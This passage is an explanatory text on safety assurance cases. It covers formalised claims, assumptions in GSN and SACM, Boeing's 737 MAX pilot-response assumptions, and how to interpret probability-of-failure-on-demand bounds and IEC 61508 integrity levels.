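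The labels can also help when a term's meaning shifts within a case. Authors choose labels from a list for the whole case, so they have to decide whether "software" means the autopilot or everything on the drone. Labels make it easier to update a case automatically, too. In *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance* (2024), Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues simulated a code change that introduced a software library with a known security flaw. An analysis tool detected that a required property no longer held, and the system attached a defeater to the affected claim.

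### Objections to formal claims

Graydon gives an example of how a formal argument can go wrong. Suppose a computer has these premises:

- Desert Bank is a bank.
- A bank is adjacent to a river.
- If X is a Z, and a Z is adjacent to Y, then X is adjacent to Y.

The computer concludes that Desert Bank is adjacent to a river. A person can see that "bank" means a financial institution in the first premise and the edge of a river in the second, but the computer processes the same symbol in both. Translating the premises into logic leaves the ambiguity in what the symbol refers to, which the computer can't check.

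A reasoning tool can show that an argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises, but not that it is sound, which also requires true premises. For example, the ArduCopter sideclaim is labelled "explored as a means of compliance". The tool applies the rule even though people can explore a method and find that it doesn't work.

Translating a claim into symbols can also change its meaning. Graydon uses the claim that an aircraft's thrust reversers, which help it slow down after landing, "are inhibited when the aircraft is not on the ground". This becomes a rule that if the aircraft is not on the ground, the reversers are not enabled. An aircraft whose reversers never work would satisfy that rule. A pilot reading the English sentence would probably expect them to work on the ground, so the formula may leave out half of what the author meant. Bueno Momčilović and colleagues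 acknowledge that their translation of the GSN standard into logical rules involved some interpretation. To limit bias, they went through the whole document three times, and all the co-authors reviewed the results.

The labels in the ArduCopter case are simpler than full logic, so they are easier to write but capture less of the meaning. If "pfd below 10⁻⁵" and "pfd below 10⁻⁴" are just two labels, the tool can't infer the second from the first unless someone adds a rule. The sentence and its labels can also stop matching if an author edits one and forgets to update the other.

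The broader objection to formal arguments is that nobody has shown their benefits outweigh their drawbacks. Graydon surveyed 20 papers proposing formal assurance arguments or similar techniques. Six claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in an argument's conclusions, but none provided substantial evidence for this. None of the 45 fallacies in the three real safety arguments was strictly formal, meaning an error in the form of an argument, whatever its words mean. The most common problem (16 instances) was giving the wrong reasons for a claim. Mechanical checking could miss this if the author wrote the bad reasoning into a rule.

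This criticism applies less strongly to Murugesan and colleagues, because they keep the English text for human readers and let engineers write rules about the subject matter. These rules can catch errors of meaning, but only those that someone anticipated. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from authors and evaluators on case studies in aviation and nuclear power. Graydon had asked for more demanding evidence, from experiments that measure how many errors reviewers miss without formal checking, how long formalisation takes and how much harder it makes an argument to understand.

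### Language models that write, translate and challenge claims

Adding labels to hundreds of claims is tedious, so Murugesan and colleagues use language models to extract the labels from each sentence, though they describe this support as limited. A wrong label is easy to miss because the reasoning tool still runs normally with it.

Other researchers have used language models to write assurance cases from templates and to suggest defeaters. Yu and colleagues tested whether models can review existing cases. They collected human-written cases for healthcare, automotive and computing systems and converted diagrams into structured text where necessary. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then reviewed the cases.

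The reviews followed four criteria from the GSN standard: whether the model could follow the argument, whether its structure was correct, whether it was complete and unambiguous, and whether its premises were strong enough to support its conclusions. For each criterion, a model rated the case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Yu and colleagues compared a basic prompt with one that broke the review into steps and another that added an example of a human review. With the more detailed prompts, the model also had to identify each faulty element, explain the problem and suggest a correction.

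Yu and colleagues judged the models' reviews on coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. Most of the models reviewed the cases relatively well, but they sometimes made things up or gave advice too generic to help an author. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still needed. All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the ranking is of limited use.

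A review can be coherent, useful and informative but miss the one ambiguous word that makes a claim false, so the three measures don't measure how often a model errs. To measure that, researchers could plant known ambiguities in otherwise sound cases, then count how many a model finds and how often it wrongly objects to a claim. Suggested defeaters also need checking, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) covers ways to automate that.

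How much a model's error matters depends on the task. The author can dismiss an implausible second reading of a claim in a minute, but if the model mistranslates the claim, the software may check a statement that nobody made. For now, it is safer to use a model to find ways a sentence could be misread, and to let the author decide what the sentence should mean.

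## Claims declared as assumptions

The protection system's case deliberately leaves one claim unsupported: the assumption that the test demands follow the operational profile. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018) defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". The word "intentionally" distinguishes an assumption from a claim left unsupported by mistake.

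OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2020) is a standard for exchanging cases between different notations and software tools. (OMG, the Object Management Group, is an industry standards body.) In SACM, the author gives each claim a status. OMG defines these four, along with a fifth for claims that counter-evidence has defeated:

- **asserted:** the default, for a claim that should have an argument beneath it
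- **assumed:** the author declares the claim true instead of supporting it
- **axiomatic:** the author declares the claim true and sees no need for further argument
- **needs support:** the author has yet to provide the argument

Assumed and axiomatic claims look alike in a diagram because neither has anything beneath it. An axiomatic claim should be one that nobody would want evidence for. SCSC's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021) gives the example "The contractors for this project are BTR construction".

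In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, an assumption is a claim at the bottom of the argument that somebody has "specially designated and justified" (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*). The author must therefore give readers a reason for assuming it. GSN Version 2 has no such requirement, and its rules don't let an author attach a justification to an assumption.

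### Assumptions and their neighbours

Several other parts of a case are easy to confuse with assumptions. The protection system could have all of these:

| Element | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | States something that the author takes as true without support | The test demands follow the operational profile. |
| Context | Explains a term or identifies a document | "Operational profile" means the profile in the plant's demand study. |
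| Justification | Gives the reason for a claim's wording or for an approach | The plant's safety rules require a numerical target. |
| Undeveloped claim | Marks a claim whose support is still to come | The test oracle is sound (review in progress). |
| Sideclaim | States a condition that makes an argument step sound | The four subclaims cover every condition that the theory requires. |
| Residual doubt | Records a doubt that people have examined and accepted | The clock in the test log may be a few milliseconds out. |

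A claim can be both a sideclaim and an assumption, because "sideclaim" describes its place in the argument and "assumption" its lack of support. A residual doubt is closer to the opposite of an assumption, because it states what might be wrong. The Assurance 2.0 software treats an assumption as true and a residual doubt as false.

Context causes the most trouble, because a reference to a document can hide a claim about it. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, imagines two people reviewing different parts of a case that cites a list of hazards as context. The first thinks the reference only identifies the list and needs no checking. The second takes it as a claim that the list is complete, and supposes that the first has checked it. Neither checks the list, so the system could enter service with a significant hazard that nobody has dealt with. Graydon proposes using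 context only to define terms and presenting any claim about the list as a claim.

Justifications can hide claims too. One of SCSC's sample arguments contains the justification "SIL apportionment is correct and complete". (A safety integrity level, or SIL, is one of four grades in the standard IEC 61508, each tied to a band of failure probabilities.) The justification is an engineering judgement that each part of the system has the right grade, and it could easily be wrong. However, the conversion rules in SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* turn every justification into an axiomatic claim. SCSC acknowledges that a reader could reasonably question the grades in this example. The statement would be clearer as an assumption, or better still as a goal with support.

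### What depends on an assumption

A case with an assumption establishes its top claim only if the assumption is true. If the test demands don't follow the operational profile, the protection system's tests don't show that its pfd is below 10⁻⁴. The pfd might still be that low, but the engineers would need another reason to believe it.

Each assumption narrows what the author has shown. SCSC gives the deliberately silly example "The system is safe on Tuesdays". Even a flawless argument for that claim would be no use to a regulator who has to approve the system for the whole week. An assumption about temperature, maintenance or staffing can limit a claim in the same way, but less obviously.

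Assumptions also limit confidence. The argument's logic treats an assumption as true, but assessors can give it a probability. If they are 92% confident in one assumption, they can't be more than 92% confident that everything the argument relies on is true, however good the evidence for the rest.

GSN Version 2 defines the scope of an assumption as "the entire argument", but it also states that an assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole of the argument supporting that goal. These definitions don't quite agree, because the argument supporting a goal may be just one branch of the case.

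The difference matters for the plant described earlier, which cuts the electricity in a fire but needs electric pumps for a coolant leak. Suppose the author assumes in the fire branch that the electricity is off, and in the leak branch that it is on. Under the first statement, both assumptions apply everywhere and contradict each other. Under the second, each applies only in its own branch, so they don't conflict.

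The second statement is the better guide to where an author can use an assumption, and SCSC repeats it for assumptions attached to strategies. But the top claim depends on both branches and therefore on both assumptions, which can't both be true if a fire causes a leak. Reviewers should therefore compare all the assumptions in a case with each other, wherever they appear in the diagram.

### When an assumption is legitimate

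GSN doesn't restrict what an author may assume, so an author who is short of evidence could declare every hard-to-support claim an assumption and still have a complete diagram. Four questions help to distinguish a reasonable assumption from a claim the author should have supported.

Adelard's *Goal structuring notation* suggests using assumptions for matters that another party addresses. For example, the manufacturer of a protection system might assume that the plant will supply it with electricity within its rated voltage. The plant's operator has to know about this assumption and accept it, or it may go unchecked. If the operator has an assurance case that covers the supply, the manufacturer can cite the claim there instead of assuming it.

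Assumptions differ in whether people can monitor them while the system is in use. A voltmeter can show within moments that the supply voltage has left its rated range. Other assumptions may fail without anyone noticing, or their failure may become visible only through an accident.

A claim may not need to be declared as an assumption if the author could get evidence for it now. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an assumption about how many sensors will fail, and suggest that if historical data and reliability analysis support the estimate, it should perhaps have its own argument. If the evidence is expected later, the author should mark the claim as undeveloped, so that nobody mistakes a temporary gap for a permanent decision.

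A simple way to test how much the conclusion depends on an assumption is to suppose that the assumption is false and see what is left of the argument. If the top claim would still hold with a slightly weaker bound, the assumption is fairly harmless.

A claim doesn't have to pass all four tests. The last two matter most in combination, because if the conclusion depends heavily on a claim and the author could get evidence for it, the author should get it. If no evidence is available, the assumption may be unavoidable, but the author should then state it next to the top claim so that decision-makers see it.

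The claim about the voltage does well on these tests. GSN's own examples do worse.

SCSC's first example of an assumption is "All credible hazards have been identified", attached to an argument that the engineers have eliminated all hazards. Finding the hazards is usually part of the developers' own job, so they can't leave it to somebody else. Monitoring helps only a little, since an accident may be the first sign of a missed hazard. A recognised method of hazard analysis and records of who applied it can provide evidence for the claim. The conclusion depends almost completely on the claim, because a case that deals perfectly with nineteen out of twenty hazards doesn't show that the system is safe.

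The claim therefore needs support. SCSC makes "All relevant hazards are identified" a goal in a later example in the same document. Similarly, when Graydon revises a published argument about an insulin pump, he adds the goal that the hazard log contains all credible hazards.

In Assurance 2.0, completeness is a sideclaim, which normally needs support just as a subclaim does. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, a reviewer attaches a defeater to such a sideclaim, suggesting that the author has overlooked some cases. The software treats the top claim as unsupported until somebody investigates. An author could still declare the sideclaim an assumption, but would have to justify doing so.

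The other example is "System X has no common-mode failures". SCSC describes an author wrongly entering this as context for a goal about the system's failure rate, and recommends making it an assumption. That is an improvement because it shows readers that the claim could be false. But the claim is about the design, so the designers are responsible for it. They can look for evidence by checking whether components share a power supply, a room or software. Monitoring offers little protection because such failures may be rare and can disable several components the first time they occur.

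The failure rate can depend heavily on this claim. Suppose a system has two channels and fails only if both fail in the same year, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so. If the channels fail independently, the chance of both failing is one in a million. If just 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, the chance is about eleven in a million. Elsewhere in the standard, SCSC notes that a review might find that an argument like this needs to demonstrate that there are no common causes of failure, which is better than assuming there are none. A later section covers how engineers argue that two channels are independent.

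### An assumed test oracle

Bloomfield and Rushby use an invented example to show how much can depend on an assumption. Engineers test some software and want to conclude that it is correct, but their argument assumes that the test oracle is correct. They then replace this assumption with a supported claim, partly by checking that the specification is testable, meaning that tests based on it are likely to reveal whether it matches what people want.

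To compare the two versions, Bloomfield and Rushby use a Bayesian belief network. This is a diagram of which judgements depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each. When the user fixes one judgement, the software recalculates the others. The main inputs are:

- The specification has a 99% chance of being correct.
- If the specification is correct, the system has a 99% chance of being correct. Otherwise, the chance is 50%.
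- A correct specification has a 95% chance of passing the testability check, and an incorrect one has a 20% chance.
- If the specification is correct, the oracle has a 99% chance of being correct when the specification passes the check and a 70% chance when it doesn't. If the specification is incorrect, the oracle is almost certainly wrong too.

The published results are as follows:

| Probability | Oracle assumed | Specification passes the check |
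|---|---|---|
| An incorrect system passes the tests | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| A correct system passes the tests | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| A system that passes is correct | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| A system that fails is correct | 59.21% | 36.33% |

Without the check, about a third of incorrect systems pass, because a mistake in the specification can affect both the system and the oracle. The oracle may then approve behaviour it should reject. Given the inputs, the oracle is wrong only about 3% of the time overall, but about 35% of the time when the system is incorrect. Requiring the specification to pass the check reduces the 35% to about 10%. An assumption that is very probable overall can therefore be much less probable in the situations where people rely on it.

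Bloomfield and Rushby say they "plucked from the air" the probabilities in this example, so the results don't describe any real system. The first row also contains a discrepancy. According to the published inputs, an incorrect system passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% of the time with a bad one, so the overall figure can't be above 30%. Recalculating from these inputs gives 13.7% without the check and 7.6% with it. The published figures would require a bad oracle to pass about 86% of incorrect systems, not 30%. The check still helps, but by less than the published results suggest.

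The aviation guidelines DO-178C may rest on similar reasoning. One of their objectives is that engineers should be able to verify each low-level requirement. Meeting this objective makes a good oracle easier to build, but doesn't show that the oracle is right. In their revised argument, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore support the claim about the oracle with reviews of the oracle itself as well as the check on the specification.

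### Pilot response in the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed shortly after take-off, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly to a certain kind of fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations, and its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines what went wrong with this assumption. Boeing's assessment followed aviation regulations and wasn't a tree of claims, but its assumptions had the same function as those in an assurance case.

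The fault involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier models, and they tended to push the nose up when the plane met the oncoming air at a steep angle. Boeing added MCAS to counteract this. A sensor on each side of the plane measured the angle. If either reading was too high during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

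Boeing had to assess how dangerous it would be if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. It classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determined which safety requirements the design had to meet. Boeing told the NTSB that it had made assumptions in this work, including these four:

- Pilots readily recognise the unwanted movement and can counteract it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
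- Counteracting it doesn't require exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to reduce the increased force on the controls.
- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised for the failure.

Boeing used the same assumptions for the flight controls of all its models. These assumptions were consistent with the rules and guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The third assumption appears almost word for word in an FAA circular on flight testing.

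Boeing also had some evidence from simulator tests, in which engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would and pilots assessed the hazard. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and feel the control column become heavier. But the engineers didn't simulate the causes of the fault, such as a sensor that wrongly reports a steep angle. Such a reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produces alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The tests could therefore show, at most, how pilots respond when the stabiliser is the only problem.

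On three flights, pilots faced all of these at once. The first was the Indonesian plane's previous flight, with a different crew. One sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other, and the stick shaker ran for the whole flight. The pilots countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the plane was making them automatically. The captain disconnected the stabiliser's motor with the cutout switches. He turned the motor back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

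On the next flight, the sensors disagreed by the same amount. The stabiliser moved the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The new crew used the switches on the control wheel to counter each movement, but they didn't fully counter the last few, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea.

In November 2018, the FAA tried to make the assumption true by ordering a change to the flight manual. The new text described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to turn off the motor with the cutout switches and leave it off. In Ethiopia four months later, the crew discussed the switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the plane was still out of balance, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the nose up. The data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

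The NTSB found that the crews had responded differently on the three flights, and that none of the responses matched Boeing's assumptions. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. The NTSB said it had not analysed the crews' actions, which was a task for the investigations still under way in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

The assumption about pilots does well on the first of the four tests, because somebody else was responsible for the response and the regulator allowed manufacturers to rely on it, though neither fact made the assumption true. It does badly on the test about evidence, because Boeing already had a simulator in which it could have reproduced the other alerts, and on the test about dependence, because the "major" classification depended on a prompt response. Monitoring might have helped after the first of the three flights.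 However, the NTSB reports that the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, and does not mention him reporting the stabiliser's movements.

The problem extended beyond one aircraft. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found that no methods existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. By 2019 the NTSB thought that better methods probably existed, but regulators didn't require them. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, which included developing methods to validate assumptions about pilots, re-examining the assumptions that FAA guidance permits, and checking other airliners' safety assessments that rely on those assumptions.

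### Monitoring and challenging assumptions

In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer can attach a defeater to an assumption. The assumption and every claim that relies on it then count as unsupported until somebody resolves the doubt. The author therefore has to give a reason for a claim that previously needed no evidence.

For the 737 MAX, a reviewer might have written "the simulator tests leave out the other alerts that a faulty sensor would cause". This objection would have undercut the evidence without predicting how pilots would behave, and new simulator tests would have been the obvious way to answer it.

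Once the system is in use, somebody has to watch for signs that an assumption has failed. This is easiest when the assumption includes a number. For example, SCSC notes that a fault tree analysis may assume a number of operating hours per year, which the operator can compare with the plant's records. The protection system's operational profile is harder to monitor. If demands occur about once a year, it could take decades to find out that the tests used the wrong mix of demands. But a single demand of a kind that the tests never included would be reason enough to re-examine the assumption.

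The author should decide in advance what will happen if an assumption fails. One option is to restrict how people use the system until the assumption holds again. Another is to weaken the claim that relied on the assumption and revise every claim further up the argument that depended on the stronger version. Engineers can also change the system, and Bloomfield and colleagues mention adding a runtime monitor, a component that detects a dangerous condition during operation and prevents it from causing harm. The argument then needs claims about the monitor, including that it detects the condition in time.

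## What a bound on the probability of failure on demand says

To calculate a system's pfd, an engineer would list every demand that the system could meet in use and add up the probabilities of those on which it fails. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives a formula for software that always responds to the same demand in the same way. In slightly simpler symbols, it is

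pfd = Σ P(*x*) × F(*x*)

The sum covers every possible demand *x*. P(*x*) is the probability that a demand in use is *x*, and these probabilities make up the operational profile. F(*x*) is 1 if the system fails on *x* and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the protection software fails on only two demands, whose probabilities P(*x*) are 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. Its pfd is their sum, 7 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the bound of 10⁻⁴.

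A demand in this sense is a series of sensor readings. Software that has to detect a fast rise in temperature, for example, needs more than one reading, and *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) treats all the readings since the software last restarted as one input. Two coolant leaks in which the pressure falls at different speeds are therefore different demands, and the software might handle one and fail on the other.

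### Where chance comes in

A program has a probability of failure even though it fails systematically. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, recall discussions in the 1970s in which experts argued that systematic failure made probabilities meaningless. "Systematic" means only that a program that has failed in certain circumstances will fail whenever exactly the same circumstances return, and nobody knows when they will return. The next incident at the plant might be a leak, a power cut or a stuck valve, and the pfd is the probability that it will be a demand on which the software fails.

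A panel of specialists considered the same question for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2008. *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017) quotes the panel's conclusion that software failure is "basically a deterministic process", which engineers describe with probabilities because their knowledge is incomplete. This explanation combines two uncertainties that Zhao separates, one about which demands make the software fail and the other about which demands will arrive. Someone with a complete list of the failing demands and their probabilities would know the pfd exactly, but still couldn't predict whether the next demand would be on the list. Without the list, people are also uncertain about the pfd itself, which the next section covers.

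Because the formula weights each failure by how often it occurs, the number of faults in a program is a poor indicator of its pfd. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

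For the same reason, finding a demand on which the software fails shows that the pfd is above zero, but not whether it is above 10⁻⁴. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of a small monitoring program with a fault that can only affect inputs of 50 or more. Such inputs make up about 0.6% of those in use, so the program fails on at most about that share, even if nobody knows which of the large inputs cause a failure.

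### What the number leaves open

The claim "the pfd is below 10⁻⁴" is incomplete until its author specifies the system's boundary and version, what counts as a failure and as a demand, the operational profile, and the period.

The system boundary determines which failures the bound covers. Software can calculate that a reactor should shut down, but electrical and mechanical equipment has to carry out the shutdown. A bound for the software alone therefore doesn't cover a broken sensor or a jammed control rod. Chu and colleagues tested a control system for an experimental loop at a test reactor in Idaho as a sealed unit, so their results covered its hardware, software and internal communication together. They left out causes of failure that could disable both this system and other equipment at the plant.

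The definition of failure is just as important. Chu and colleagues counted a missing shutdown signal as a failure but excluded unnecessary shutdowns from their study. In their 10,000 simulated demands, some signals came early or late, probably because the input and output modules were inaccurate. Whether a late signal is a failure depends on the time limit in the claim.

Whether a failure counts may also depend on whether it was dangerous. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a chemical reactor in which a sensor wrongly reports a spike in temperature and the emergency cooling fails to start. The safety function has failed, but the vessel was never too hot. They point out that IEC 61508 defines "software safety integrity" in terms of dangerous failures only, so this failure wouldn't count towards software safety integrity but would count in a plain assessment of the function's reliability.

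For a reactor, a demand is a plant condition that requires a safety system to act. A protection system can have a different pfd for each type of accident, because a large coolant leak and a ruptured steam generator tube produce different patterns of readings and exercise different parts of the program. The operational profile specifies how often each type occurs and how much demands within a type vary.

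Engineers have to construct this profile because real demands are rare. Chu and colleagues started from the test reactor's probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how component failures could lead to accidents. They selected 200 combinations of failures and sampled them according to their estimated frequencies. For each sample, they chose further details at random, such as how long a valve took to close, from 15 to 45 seconds. A simulation of the reactor converted each scenario into sensor signals. Every scenario began with the reactor at full power, so the results don't directly apply to incidents that begin at half power.

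The version matters because a change to the program can alter which demands it fails on. An update might correct one failure and introduce another on a more common demand. The period matters because hardware wears out, and because the mix of demands changes with the plant's equipment and operating practices.

### The full claim

With these details, the top claim for the protection system might read:

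> Until the next refuelling shutdown, the Unit 1 protection system (software version 4.2, from the sensors to the breakers that release the control rods) has a probability below 10⁻⁴ of failing to open the breakers within two seconds of a demand drawn at random from those the unit meets at full power.

This sentence is long, but it is one proposition because it compares one probability with one limit. Everything else in it specifies which probability is meant. The version number, for example, only identifies the system, so the case still needs its separate subclaim that the software in the tests is the software in the plant.

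The claim also remains a single proposition when it covers a period, as long as the pfd is an average over all the demands in that period. A claim that the pfd will be below 10⁻⁴ at every moment in the period is stronger, because the average could be below 10⁻⁴ even if the pfd rose above that limit towards the end.

An author could replace the last words with "drawn at random from the profile in the plant's demand study". This is easier to support, because engineers can generate tests from the study. However, it would remain true even if the study were wrong about the plant, so the regulator couldn't use it to judge what to expect in operation. The wording above refers to the demands the unit actually receives, so the case depends on the assumption that the test demands follow the operational profile.

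In practice, authors can keep the short sentence in the box and put the definitions in context elements beside it. A Finnish requirement quoted by STUK, the country's nuclear regulator, was even shorter. It required the failure probability of an emergency shutdown to be "less than 10-5 per demand with a good confidence". The last four words refer to how sure people are of the bound. The standard definition of a claim in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) also includes a limit on uncertainty, so even the long version above would need such a limit added to meet that definition.

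### Rates, accidents and perfection

A pfd is a probability per demand, so it suits a system that acts only when a demand occurs. A system that works continuously needs a failure rate per hour. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that a household fuse does both, since it carries current all the time and breaks the circuit when the current is too high. Its failure to carry current is measured by a rate per hour, and its failure to break the circuit by a pfd.

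Confusing the two measures can lead to large errors. Continuous control software typically reads its sensors hundreds of times a second. At 100 readings a second, a 10⁻⁴ chance of failure per reading would mean a failure about every 100 seconds. For a system that acts once a year, the same probability would mean a failure about every 10,000 years on average.

To convert a pfd into a frequency of failures, multiply it by the frequency of demands:

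1 demand per year × 10⁻⁴ failures per demand = 10⁻⁴ failures per year

This is one expected failure in 10,000 years. If the demands are independent and the pfd is constant, the average wait for the first failure is also 10,000 years, but the failure could happen on the next demand. The probability of at least one failure is about 0.6% over 60 years and about 63% over 10,000 years. If the pfd is below 10⁻⁴, as the claim states, these probabilities are upper limits and the average wait is longer than 10,000 years.

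A failure to shut down doesn't necessarily cause an accident, because a second system or an operator may intervene. If these backups fail to prevent an accident in one in a hundred of the cases where the protection system fails, the frequency of accidents from this cause is 10⁻⁶ per year. That one-in-a-hundred figure has to apply to those cases. The backups' average performance across all demands could be misleading, because whatever made the protection system fail might make them fail too.

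The probability of perfection, unlike a pfd, is an assessor's degree of belief that the software will never fail in its stated use, so that its pfd is exactly zero. A 90% probability of perfection leaves a 10% chance that the software is imperfect, which doesn't mean that it fails on 10% of demands. If the assessor thinks that imperfect software would have a pfd of 10⁻³, the chance of failure on the next demand is 0.1 × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁴.

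Bloomfield and colleagues explain that the arguments for perfection and for a tiny pfd also differ. Someone might believe that a very simple program is perfect because a thorough analysis found no faults. To argue for a pfd of 10⁻¹⁰, they would have to accept that the program has faults and show that these almost never cause a failure. An assessor can therefore reasonably assign substantial probability to a pfd of zero and almost none to values just above it.

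### The bands in IEC 61508

The standard IEC 61508 groups failure probabilities into four safety integrity levels. It uses the average probability of failure on demand for functions needed at most once a year, and the frequency of dangerous failures per hour for functions that act more often or continuously.

| Level | Average pfd | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
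| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The protection system's bound of 10⁻⁴ is the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. A pfd of 9 × 10⁻⁵ is in the SIL 4 band and a pfd of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ is in the SIL 3 band, although the risks are nearly the same. Each band covers a factor of ten, so a SIL alone is less informative than a numerical value for the pfd.

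The two columns roughly correspond at one demand a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a system with that demand rate and a pfd of 10⁻⁴ fails about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, close to the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4 in the second column. With one demand every ten years, the same pfd would give a tenth of that failure rate.

A SIL can also refer to either the target for a safety function or the level its developers have achieved. A later section covers whether following the standard's process rules for a SIL shows that a system meets the numerical target.

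These bands come from the current, second edition of the standard, published in 2010. According to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, voting on the third edition of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, but the text is still in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. The significant changes Genorma lists include a clearer distinction between the SIL a function requires and the "systematic capability" developers achieve, a grade for protection against design faults. Genorma doesn't list any change to the bands.

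### Hardware that wears out and designs that don't

The table uses an *average* pfd because the pfd of hardware can change from day to day. Suppose a relay can fail without anyone noticing until the next inspection. The relay almost certainly works just after an inspection, but the longer it goes without another, the more likely it is to have failed.

If such failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability that the relay has failed by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), or approximately λ*t* when λ*t* is small. If engineers inspect the relay at intervals of *T* and repair any failure, this probability rises from zero to about λ*T* between inspections and returns to zero after each one. The average pfd is therefore about λ*T*/2, as *Les Probabilités Défaillance comme Indicateurs de Performance des Barrières Techniques de Sécurité* (2009) derives for a single channel.

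With a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and an inspection every 30 days (720 hours), the average pfd is 0.0036. Just before an inspection, the probability of failure is twice that. To meet the bound of 10⁻⁴ with a single relay, the engineers would have to inspect it every 20 hours.

A more practical solution is to install three channels and require any two to work. If the channels fail independently, the average pfd is then about (λ*T*)², or 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ with the same failure rate and monthly inspections.

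Design faults don't fit this calculation. A fault in the software is there from the first day, so its probability doesn't grow between inspections. An inspection doesn't reset it to zero either, because software that passed a routine test last month will pass the same test this month. If all three channels run the same program and receive the same readings, they will all fail on the same demands, so the third channel gives no protection against the fault.

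*Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014) calculates pfd as the time a system is unavailable divided by its total time in service. This makes sense for a broken relay, which is unavailable until someone repairs it. Faulty software, however, may be able to handle a large leak but not a small one at the same moment, so it has no definite period of unavailability. For design faults, engineers have to add up the probabilities of the demands on which the system would fail.

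A bound on the whole system has to cover both kinds of failure. Adding the hardware and software pfds gives a cautious estimate of the system's pfd. If the hardware's average pfd is 5.2 × 10⁻⁵, the software's pfd must be below 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ to keep the total under 10⁻⁴. An author who presents the hardware figure alone as the system's pfd has assumed that the design is perfect.

### When the profile changes

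Software doesn't wear out, but its pfd can still change if the plant around it changes. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, treat a protection system's pfd as a weighted average across classes of demand. In their example profile, the rarest of five classes makes up 0.2% of demands and the most common makes up 50%.

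Suppose the software fails on 4% of demands in the rarest class, which makes up 0.2% of all demands, and never fails in the others. Its pfd is 0.002 × 0.04, or 8 × 10⁻⁵. Then an ageing valve makes the rare incidents more frequent, raising their share of demands to 10.2%, while the share of the most common class falls to 40%. The pfd is now 0.102 × 0.04, or about 4.1 × 10⁻³, 51 times as high. The program is the same, but its pfd has moved from the SIL 4 band to the SIL 2 band. With one demand a year, the expected time between failures falls from 12,500 years to about 245.

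This is hard to detect with tests based on the old profile. Bishop and Povyakalo consider 3,000 successful tests, only six of which are in the rarest class. With the original profile, the tests support a bound of about 10⁻³ at 95% confidence. After the same shift in the profile, the bound rises to 4 × 10⁻², about 40 times higher. Adding 300 tests of the rare class would limit the increase to a factor of about 2.2. Adding 300 tests to every class would preserve the original bound as long as no class's share changed by more than ten percentage points.

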